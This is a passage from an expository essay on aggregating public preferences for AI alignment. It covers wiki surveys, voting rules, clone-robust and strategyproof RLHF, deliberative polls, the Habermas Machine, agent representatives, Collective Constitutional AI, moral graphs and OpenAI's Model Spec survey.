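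The tool has spread since then. Salganik and Levy counted about 6,000 surveys and 7 million responses in 2015, and Citizens Foundation's *All Our Ideas* now reports 30,957 surveys and more than 69 million votes. The foundation, which maintains the software, helped New Jersey's task force on AI survey workers in August 2024. Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024) reports that more than 2,200 private-sector workers ranked 96 potential problems, such as older workers losing their jobs, and that the task force drew on the results in its report to the governor.

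The team used language models to write the 96 statements (Citizens Foundation, 2025). The State of New Jersey mentioned workers' hopes as well as their concerns in its official announcement (*New Jersey Becomes First State to Survey Workers About Generative Artificial Intelligence*), but a ranking of problems can't show whether people expected more good than harm. The New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Task Force asked which of two effects would be bigger (*Over the next five years, what will be the biggest effect*), so someone could rank a problem low because they thought it unlikely, even if it was the one they would most want the state to prevent.

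### Scoring hundreds of ideas from a few answers each

New York's 269 ideas make 36,046 pairs, which is more than the 31,893 responses, so some pairs received none. To fill these gaps, Salganik and Levy estimate how much each respondent values each idea. They assume that people choose according to Thurstone's model and that the values different people place on an idea follow a normal distribution. An idea's score, from 0 to 100, is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another randomly chosen idea. This is an estimate of its Borda score.

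New York's table has about 386,000 entries, or 12 for every response. A respondent's row depends mostly on their own answers if they answered hundreds of pairs, but mostly on other people's if they answered three. Some respondents left before certain ideas were submitted, so they can't have seen those ideas.

Filling gaps this way is reasonable when opinions cluster around an average, but riskier when people fall into camps. Suppose one of the 49 in the carbon example compares only the balanced summary with declining. Everyone answers that question the same way, so their answer doesn't show which camp they are in. The model would estimate that they have a middling opinion of the answer that states a view, when they actually rank it last.

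### Near-copies

Letting anyone add options makes the list more likely to contain clones, which are nearly identical options. Suppose someone adds a slightly clumsier wording of an existing answer, and all 100 people rank it just below the original. With four options, Borda's rule gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

| Answer | Points from each of the 51 | Points from each of the 49 | Total |
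|---|---|---|---|
| View | 3 | 1 | 202 |
| Copy of view | 2 | 0 | 102 |
| Balanced | 1 | 3 | 198 |
| Decline | 0 | 2 | 98 |

Stating a view trailed the balanced summary by 102 to 149 before the copy was added, but now it wins. It gains 100 points by beating its own copy, while the balanced summary gains only 49. One copy is enough only because it is slightly worse than the original. If people were evenly split between the two wordings, it would take 49 versions of the answer before any of them overtook the balanced summary. If someone also added a clumsier copy of the balanced summary, the original summary would lead again, by 298 to 253.

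Copies have less effect on rules based on head-to-head majorities. The option of stating a view remains the Condorcet winner however many copies anyone adds. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries either, but that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however small the difference. For example, if two answers tie, a slightly better version of one can receive all the probability.

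In AI training, clones appear without anyone plotting. The candidate answers usually come from a language model, which tends to say the same few things in many different wordings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is sensitive to near-copies and propose a weighted version that is not. They picture every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight, *w*, equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. The log-likelihood then becomes the sum over ordered pairs of

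*w*(A) × *w*(B) × P(A,B) × log *F*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

together with a similarly weighted penalty on large utilities.

In one of their examples, the space is a square and three answers are at its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth answer is then added close to one of the answers weighted 0.375. Those two now have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. A closer copy would change the other weights even less.

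The weighted fit ranks answers by their average win rate, counting each opponent according to its weight. Suppose the original view and its copy each get a sixth of the weight, and the balanced summary and declining each get a third. The balanced summary then scores 66% and stating a view scores 59% (counting half a win for an answer against itself), so the copy no longer changes the winner. The formal guarantee does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes people split almost evenly between near-identical answers.

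Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The weighted scores barely changed. The researchers built this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it does not show how often near-copies distort real training data.

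The remedy needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one is difficult. A measure based on wording would treat "the government should tax carbon" and "the government should not tax carbon" as copies, because they share nearly all their words, and would make two opposed positions share one weight. A measure based on political position would separate them, but might merge a careful argument with a slogan for the same side. Halpern and colleagues note that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding which answers count as close. Camps that disagree about a contested value may also disagree about which answers are close.

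### Choosing the pairs

The simplest way to choose pairs is at random. Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, study a procedure that repeatedly picks a random person and two random ideas, and counts how often each idea wins. With *m* ideas, a number of comparisons proportional to

(*m*/ε²) × log(*m*/δ)

is enough to come within an error of ε of the Borda ranking, except with probability δ. An error of 5% means that changing at most 5% of the comparisons involving each idea could make the result exactly right. The number of participants does not appear in the formula, so the more people take part, the fewer questions each has to answer. Finding an approximate Condorcet winner is harder. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many comparisons for Borda, but the guarantee for Condorcet needs about 16 times as many.

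Lee and colleagues checked the formula on a reform of Finland's off-road traffic law, for which 308 people evaluated ideas on 41 topics. Extrapolating from these data, they estimate that 1,000 people could rank 100 ideas to within 5% by making 19 comparisons each, or to within 10% by making eight. That is accurate enough to separate strong ideas from weak ones, but not to rank two that are nearly tied. With the copy on the list, the totals of 202 and 198 are 2% apart, so a 5% error could put either answer first.

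The Finnish data also suggest that short rankings collect information faster than pairwise comparisons. People took longer to rank three proposals than to compare two, but the time per unit of information fell by 33%, and by 63% when they ranked six. Short rankings also provide several linked answers from the same person.

Random pairing wastes effort on lopsided comparisons. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to choose the next pair, usually one whose outcome is hard to predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated such methods for 100 items. Their best method is inspired by the Swiss system in chess, which pairs players with similar scores. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

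That saving has drawbacks. Organisers can't prepare all the pairs in advance, because each round depends on the last. In the simpler versions, which use chess-style ratings, an item's final rating also depends on the order in which it was compared with other items, and the order of items in the middle of the ranking remains uncertain. Salganik and Levy add that the most informative questions may be ones people don't enjoy, so organisers could learn more from each answer but get fewer answers.

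The simulations also assume that every item has one true value, which people perceive with some noise. When people disagree about values, asking mostly about close contests can change the result as well as the effort required, because the fitted scores may then rank the options differently from the Borda order. In the carbon example, the winner changes only when the questions heavily favour close contests, but a smaller imbalance could be enough in a closer contest. Organisers can correct for this by giving more weight to answers on rarely shown pairs, provided they recorded each pair's chance of appearing and that chance was never zero.

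### Who takes part

New York and the OECD opened their surveys to anyone, so Salganik and Levy draw conclusions only about the respondents, not about New Yorkers or the world's teachers in general. They describe a wiki survey as a way of interacting with people rather than sampling them, and suggest combining it with a random sample or an online panel.

A small difference in turnout can decide a close question. If people who favour the balanced summary are 5% more likely to take part than people who favour stating a view, a public that splits 51 to 49 for stating a view will produce a survey that leans towards the balanced summary. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers wouldn't help if they took part for the same reasons. A random sample does improve as it grows, but it takes almost 10,000 people to reduce the usual margin of error to one percentage point.

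Volunteers also differ in how much they contribute. In both surveys, a few answered a great many pairs and many answered only a few. Keeping only ten answers from each person who gave at least ten would have discarded about 75% of the responses. But using every response gives more weight to the people who answer more often. If the 49 people who prefer the balanced summary each answered twice as often as the 51 who prefer stating a view, a plain tally would favour the balanced summary by 98 to 51.

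Salganik and Levy's score partly avoids this by counting every respondent's row equally. But the rows of people who answered little consist mostly of estimates, which depend on the people who answered a lot. Heavy contributors therefore still have extra influence, though it is harder to see. This also means that 31,893 responses from 1,436 people provide less information about a population than one response each from 31,893 people.

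Consultations on AI sample questions as well as people, since nobody can ask about every prompt a model might receive. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, analyses this double sampling. Each observation is one random person's view on one random issue, and the organiser picks a policy, meaning an answer to every issue, from some set of candidates. When each issue has two possible answers, the sample gives every candidate's rate of agreement with the public to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, once its size reaches a constant times

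(*V*/ε²) × (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

*V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can together give every possible combination of answers. A very flexible set will contain a candidate that matches the sampled answers by luck and does badly elsewhere. Qiu compares this to politicians who tailor their message to a few flagship issues.

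The candidate that agrees most with the sample then has a true rate of agreement at most 2ε below that of the best candidate. Its true rate is at most ε below its sample rate. Its sample rate is at least as high as the best candidate's sample rate, which is at most ε below the best candidate's true rate.

The theorem assumes that both people and issues are sampled from the right distributions. For people, the right distribution is the population, but for issues, somebody has to decide how important each one is. A collection of prompts that happened to occur to crowdworkers is not weighted by importance. Average agreement can also be high while the same minority loses on every issue, and a larger sample would not change that. Qiu proves that versions of Arrow's impossibility theorem return when issues have three or more possible answers, so sampling does not avoid it.

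### Answering strategically

People who understand how a consultation works can try to exploit it. Random pairing gives some protection because, with 269 ideas, a particular idea appears in only about one pair in 135. This deters a casual visitor more than it deters a computer script or a group that shares the link with its members.

Participants can also manipulate a voting rule, because a dishonest ranking can get them a better outcome than an honest one. In the cyclic group, Kemeny's rule selects stating a view, which 33 people rank last. If 19 of them claimed to prefer declining to the balanced summary, declining would beat both other answers and win. All 19 would prefer that result, since they rank declining above stating a view.

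Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any rule for picking a single winner without using chance must either be a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins, or sometimes let people gain by misreporting their rankings, provided at least three options can win. Allowing chance widens the choice of rules slightly. Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and picks that person's favourite, gives nobody a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then that person's favourite wins.

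In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two existing methods for training AI on feedback from people who disagree give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the responses that in fact matters to nobody.

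They also prove that, with *k* annotators, any method that never rewards lying can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility. Dictatorships, which pick one annotator's favourite response, illustrate this. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while an eleventh response is worth 0.99 to everybody. Picking any one annotator's favourite gives an average of 0.1, and choosing the annotator at random doesn't help. This is a worst case, and under the relaxed-majority utilities for the carbon example, random dictatorship would achieve 76% of the best possible average.

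To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions. They fit a separate model to each annotator, with a weight for each feature of the responses, and then take the median weight for each feature instead of the mean. If five people's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last person can raise the mean from 3 to 102 by reporting 500, but the median stays at 3. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. One choice among many responses then becomes a series of choices between more and less of each feature, and nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two options.

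The resulting method is approximately strategyproof, and under further restrictions it approaches the best policy as the data grow. But it requires many answers from each annotator. The error bound includes a term proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of annotators and *n* is the number of answers from each, so keeping this term constant when the number of annotators doubles takes about four times as many answers from each. That is feasible for a small panel of paid annotators, but not for a public consultation where thousands of visitors each answer a few pairs.

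Paying people for honest answers is another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for questions with no answer key. The simplest, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. That works when people are trying to report the same fact, but on contested values it penalises the minority. One of the 49 who honestly chose the balanced summary over stating a view would match a random partner slightly less than half the time, and would earn more by switching. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) tries to remove this penalty by also asking people to predict how others will answer, and rewarding answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. Even so, a few cents will not persuade someone to answer honestly if they care more about what the AI model says on carbon taxes than about the payment.

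## Deliberation before people choose

Every method so far starts from the judgements people already hold. Many of the 100 people may never have thought about whether an AI assistant should give its opinion on carbon taxes, and some might answer differently after hearing one another's reasons. Deliberation means weighing the options with other people before choosing, by discussing the arguments for and against each. Some of its supporters hoped it would lead to unanimity, which would make a voting rule unnecessary. Unanimity is unrealistic in a large group, but deliberation may still change the pattern of disagreement in a way that makes people's judgements easier to combine.

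### Preferences along a line

A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The original 100 people fit a line that runs from stating a view, through the balanced summary, to declining. The 51 have their favourite at one end, while the 49 have theirs in the middle and can rank the two ends in either order. With three options, preferences are single-peaked whenever some option is nobody's last choice, because that option can go in the middle.

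Single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles, a result that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose an odd number of people line up from left to right by their favourite option, and call the middle person's favourite M. The people whose favourite is M or further right are a majority, and they all prefer M to any option on its left. The same argument works for options on the right, so M is the Condorcet winner. Preferences over any three of the options are also single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and they cannot form a cycle. Any longer cycle would have to contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too.

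Choosing M also gives nobody a reason to lie about their favourite. Someone whose favourite is to the left of M can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of M, which makes the result worse for them.

The middle person's favourite is often a compromise, but it doesn't have to be. In the carbon example, both middle people belong to the 51, so the winning option is to state a view, which the other 49 rank last.

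### Agreeing on what the question is about

In the cyclic group, every answer is somebody's last choice. The first two camps, of 35 and 33 people, fit the same line as before, but the other 32 people do not, because they rank the balanced summary last, as less honest than stating a view. Suppose a discussion persuades these 32 that the main question is how far an assistant should enter politics. They still rank declining first, but the balanced summary becomes their second choice. It now beats stating a view by 65 to 35 and declining by 68 to 32, which removes the cycle without changing anyone's first choice.

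*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes substantive agreement (on the answer) from meta-agreement (on what the question is about). People discussing electricity might all come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal cheap but dirty, wind clean but expensive, and gas in between. Some would then rank the options wind, gas, coal and others coal, gas, wind. They would disagree completely about the answer, but their majority preferences could not cycle.

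### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues used deliberative polls to test whether discussion has this effect. The political scientist James Fishkin, one of the co-authors, devised the format. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small, randomly assigned groups, question panels of competing experts, and answer the original questions again at the end.

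The study covers nine polls of 132 to 343 participants each, who ranked three to five options on 13 issues in total. It measures the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the cyclic carbon group this share is 68%, the 35 and the 33 together. The share can't fall below two thirds with three options, because at least one option is the last choice of no more than a third of people. The minimum is a third with four options and 13% with five.

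| Attention the issue had already received | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little:** electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing in New Haven | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| **Some:** broader goals for electricity in Texas | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| **A lot:** Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The average rise across all 13 issues was 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. In that poll, half of the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In both halves, the share on tax sharing rose mainly while participants were discussing it, which suggests that the discussion itself caused most of the change.

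The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite fell on nine of the 13 issues, so people did not simply converge on an answer. Participants who knew more facts at the end moved further towards a common line, by an average of 15 points compared with 5 for the rest.

List and colleagues expected little change on the well-known issues, because everyday discussion should already have brought people close to a common line. But 75% is only a quarter of the way from the 67% minimum to a perfect fit, so the share had plenty of room to rise. The average combines a rise of 8 points among the better-informed participants with a fall of 11 points among the others.

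All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend, so although the polls made cycles less likely, they did not give any group a winner it had lacked. They had a more visible effect on which option won, with the Condorcet winner changing on eight issues. In the Australian poll, for example, the number of people whose favourite was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209, while the number who most wanted a directly elected one fell from 170 to 67.

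### Polarisation, dominance and false agreement

Discussion can also distort people's judgements. People like approval and avoid disagreement, so a group that leans one way may lean further that way after talking, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned. Confident speakers may also gain more influence than their arguments deserve. Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues reported in 2012 that men and women often get very unequal shares of speaking time.

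In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for polarisation and domination in 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They counted a group as polarised if its average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme, and as dominated if it moved towards the initial views of its men, richer members or better-educated members. Neither effect was strong or routine, and the faint tendencies ran in the opposite direction. Their measure would miss domination by a persuasive speaker whose views were not typical of an advantaged group.

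Defenders of deliberative polls credit the design. Moderators make sure everyone takes part and nobody dominates, without pushing for consensus. Random selection makes it hard for an organised campaign to fill the room, and random assignment mixes people who might otherwise talk only to those who agree with them. Software can do some of the moderating. In six middle-income countries, *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* used a video platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and intervened when people were uncivil. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, argues that such events can reduce polarisation. The evidence supports organised discussion among a random sample, but we can infer little from it about a comment thread open to anyone.

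Good moderation does less to address the worry about false agreement. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement demands far more of people than its supporters admit and leaves little room for pluralism. To fit the common line, for example, the 32 people in the cyclic group had to stop ranking the answers by honesty, the consideration that set them apart. The others may have convinced them. But if they changed because the briefing described the question as one about political influence, the organisers removed the cycle by removing a point of view. The final rankings are the same in both cases. The finding about better-informed participants doesn't settle which happened either, since the people who learn most from a briefing may also be the ones who absorb its framing.

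### The Habermas Machine

Weekend deliberative polls are expensive and involve only a few hundred people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses Fishkin's trilemma, which is that it is hard to include many people, give them an equal say and have them think carefully all at once. Elections achieve the first two goals, and deliberative polls achieve the last two.

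One attempt to ease this trade-off is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The process has four steps:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
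2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. Schulze's rule, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, combines the predicted rankings.
3. The members rank several statements chosen in this way, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
4. The system drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the members rank those.

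In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system's first statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was not a professional but had some training and was promised a bonus. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly than the mediator's after the researchers adjusted for length.

The process also brought opinions closer together. The gap between the percentages for and against a position grew by about eight points, as if four people in every hundred had changed sides. The gap did not grow among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. No group held a live conversation, so the experiment does not show whether the system does better than a well-moderated discussion. Opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so much of the effect may come from mediation rather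 than AI.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, though without the expert evidence such assemblies normally hear. Support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

### Minorities and the drafted statement

On average, the system weighted minority opinions at least in proportion to their numbers. Minorities made up 29% of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, by a measure that places each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement. That result may depend on the system's design. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions.

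Good results on average also don't guarantee a good result every time. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that Schulze's rule lets a bare majority override everyone else. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements, which the members regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the rule selects it.

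Chooi and colleagues instead propose extending Moulin's proportional veto to everything the model might write. The insulted minority could then block the insult, because they prefer nearly everything else the model might write. In tests with simulated people, Schulze's rule sometimes picked statements that a group could block by a wide margin. This veto depends on how often the model produces each kind of statement, so a biased model would change which groups can block which statements.

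Other critics question what people's endorsement shows. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the system partly because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would let AI find agreement among statements people have written, but not write the consensus itself. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. That is a reasonable use, but a developer can't learn from such a statement which answer the assistant should give.

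### A slate of statements

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements, called a slate, instead of searching for a single statement. Each statement should represent an equal share of the population. With five statements, each would represent 20 of the 100 people in the carbon example, so the group of 51 would get two or three statements and the group of 49 would get the rest.

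The method uses a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and to write new statements that suit a given group. A slate of statements is unfair if there is a fifth of the population who would all rate some missing statement above a certain level but each rate their assigned statement below it. In a study of American opinion on abortion, three of the five statements clearly supported abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The researchers checked the slate by matching 100 new participants to its statements, 20 to each.

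*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) applied related methods to opinions from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly. These methods represented participants better than ranking opinions by engagement did, except when only one opinion could be selected. A slate therefore suits an organiser who wants to show a decision-maker the range of views, but someone still has to choose the answer when the assistant can give only one.

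### Agents that deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) instead gives each user an AI representative that writes and ranks candidate statements on their behalf.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the baseline, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using mock interviews for the other four people.

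When participants rated the three processes side by side, direct participation averaged 7.6 out of 10, representation by an agent 6.9 and the baseline 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The same calculation gives 58% for the side-by-side ratings and 40% for ratings during the process, so the reported figure is the highest of the three. None of the processes included a discussion among several humans. When the researchers asked people to compare agents with such a discussion, opinion split evenly.

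A separate experiment used 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing simulated people to test what gives an agent influence. It measured influence by comparing the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact percentages. Exaggerating the percentages helped less than stating them plainly. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Using agents may therefore replace the advantage that articulate people have with an advantage for people who write better instructions or have a better model.

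Agents can also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues let them write policies in ordinary prose, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another, to bring out conflict.

Agents also may not change their minds the way the people they represent would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the survey records of people in a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed, and debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

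## Public judgements in shaping AI models

In the experiments on deliberation, people and AI agents wrote statements or divided imaginary budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked members of the public how working AI models should behave, and tried to turn the answers into training data or written rules. The organisers make choices at each of the several steps between someone's answer and a model's behaviour.

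### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A language model uses a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", to pick the better of two responses. Developers then train a model on these choices. Because a language model makes the pairwise judgements, whoever writes the principles has much of the influence that annotators would otherwise have.

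In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public supply principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender, income and region but excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

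The researchers started the list with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They also moderated the statements participants added, and 275 statements remained. They removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, as well as statements that training could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. The technical reason was sensible, but excluding the statement also kept a contested question out of the results.

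Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two constitutions would be comparable. This put the cut-off at 0.723, though they acknowledge that there was no true threshold.

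The cut-off was stricter than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It could also favour the less popular of two statements. If everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group supported a statement, it would score 0.70 and fail, even though 89% of all participants supported it. A statement with 86% support in each group would score 0.74 and pass. The rule protected the smaller group that Polis had found, but not a minority scattered across both groups, such as the 14% who opposed the second statement.

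Half of the statements scored 0.70 or more, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that people largely agree about how AI should behave. Some of this agreement probably comes from how general the statements were. Hardly anyone objects to a respectful assistant, but people who want one can disagree about whether a respectful answer on carbon taxes would state a view. Huang and colleagues raise this problem and suggest also asking people to judge particular cases.

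Next, three researchers merged similar statements so that an idea would not count more just because several people had submitted it. They then reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between responses. Participants had not said which principles mattered most or what to do when two conflicted, so the model had to settle the trade-offs.

About half the concepts in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

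The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The "Public" and "Standard" models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The Public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that checks whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Paid raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly favoured the Standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

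The Public model's answers to opinion surveys matched the views of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, two to three percentage points less closely than the Standard model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often. Its principles came from a representative sample of Americans, but they made its stated opinions less like Americans' own. That is not a failure if people want an assistant to be impartial rather than to share their views.

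The Public model was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote prompts like this one to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice any. The study also didn't measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

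### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that principles chosen this way are too vague to guide a model. Its example from the public's constitution is an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The paper instead proposes a moral graph, which also relies on pairwise judgements, but people judge which value is wiser in a given situation rather than which they prefer.

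Five hundred Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation, took part in a trial of the method. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

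A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised this on a "values card". For the abortion question, a card might list what an adviser should look for, such as more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her gain perspective. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about meaningful choices they had made themselves. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

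GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that score highly. Suppose one person judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. Both judgements raise D's score, whereas a simple count for D would include only the second.

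Klingefjord and colleagues hope that this lets expertise rise to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. To test this, they looked at 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As they counted more participants' judgements, this value climbed to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a direct vote count. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one value from about 13 conversations.

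The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers left out. So few cycles is striking for such divisive topics, but GPT-4 may be part of the reason. It chose which values to connect and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants heard the case for only one direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

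The interviews may also remove disagreement before anyone votes. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may sincerely agree that a card about finding wise mentors describes their own value. But the card leaves out their objection to abortion, which they would most want the assistant to take into account.

Participants liked the process. In a follow-up survey, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position on the graph, and the method scored higher on every question about legitimacy than two Polis consultations the researchers ran for comparison. The researchers had not yet trained an AI model, so participants were rating only the process and the graph.

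The study gives mixed evidence on whether the cards are more specific than a constitution. When participants saw a mixture of cards, they endorsed those written for other questions about as often as those written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are fairly general.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

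OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people that influenced some of the wording in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey in much more detail.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. It chose prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each prompt came with four responses, three written by a model to reflect different opinions and one from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the four responses and explained their choices for 5 to 20 prompts.

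Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself, so OpenAI compared their views with it by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the document. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

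The 80% figure compares people with one model's reading of the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the Spec is open to interpretation, and earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied it. The model might therefore predict popular choices even where the Spec gives little guidance. Having the model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec. The average also doesn't show whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or one group disagreed with most of them.

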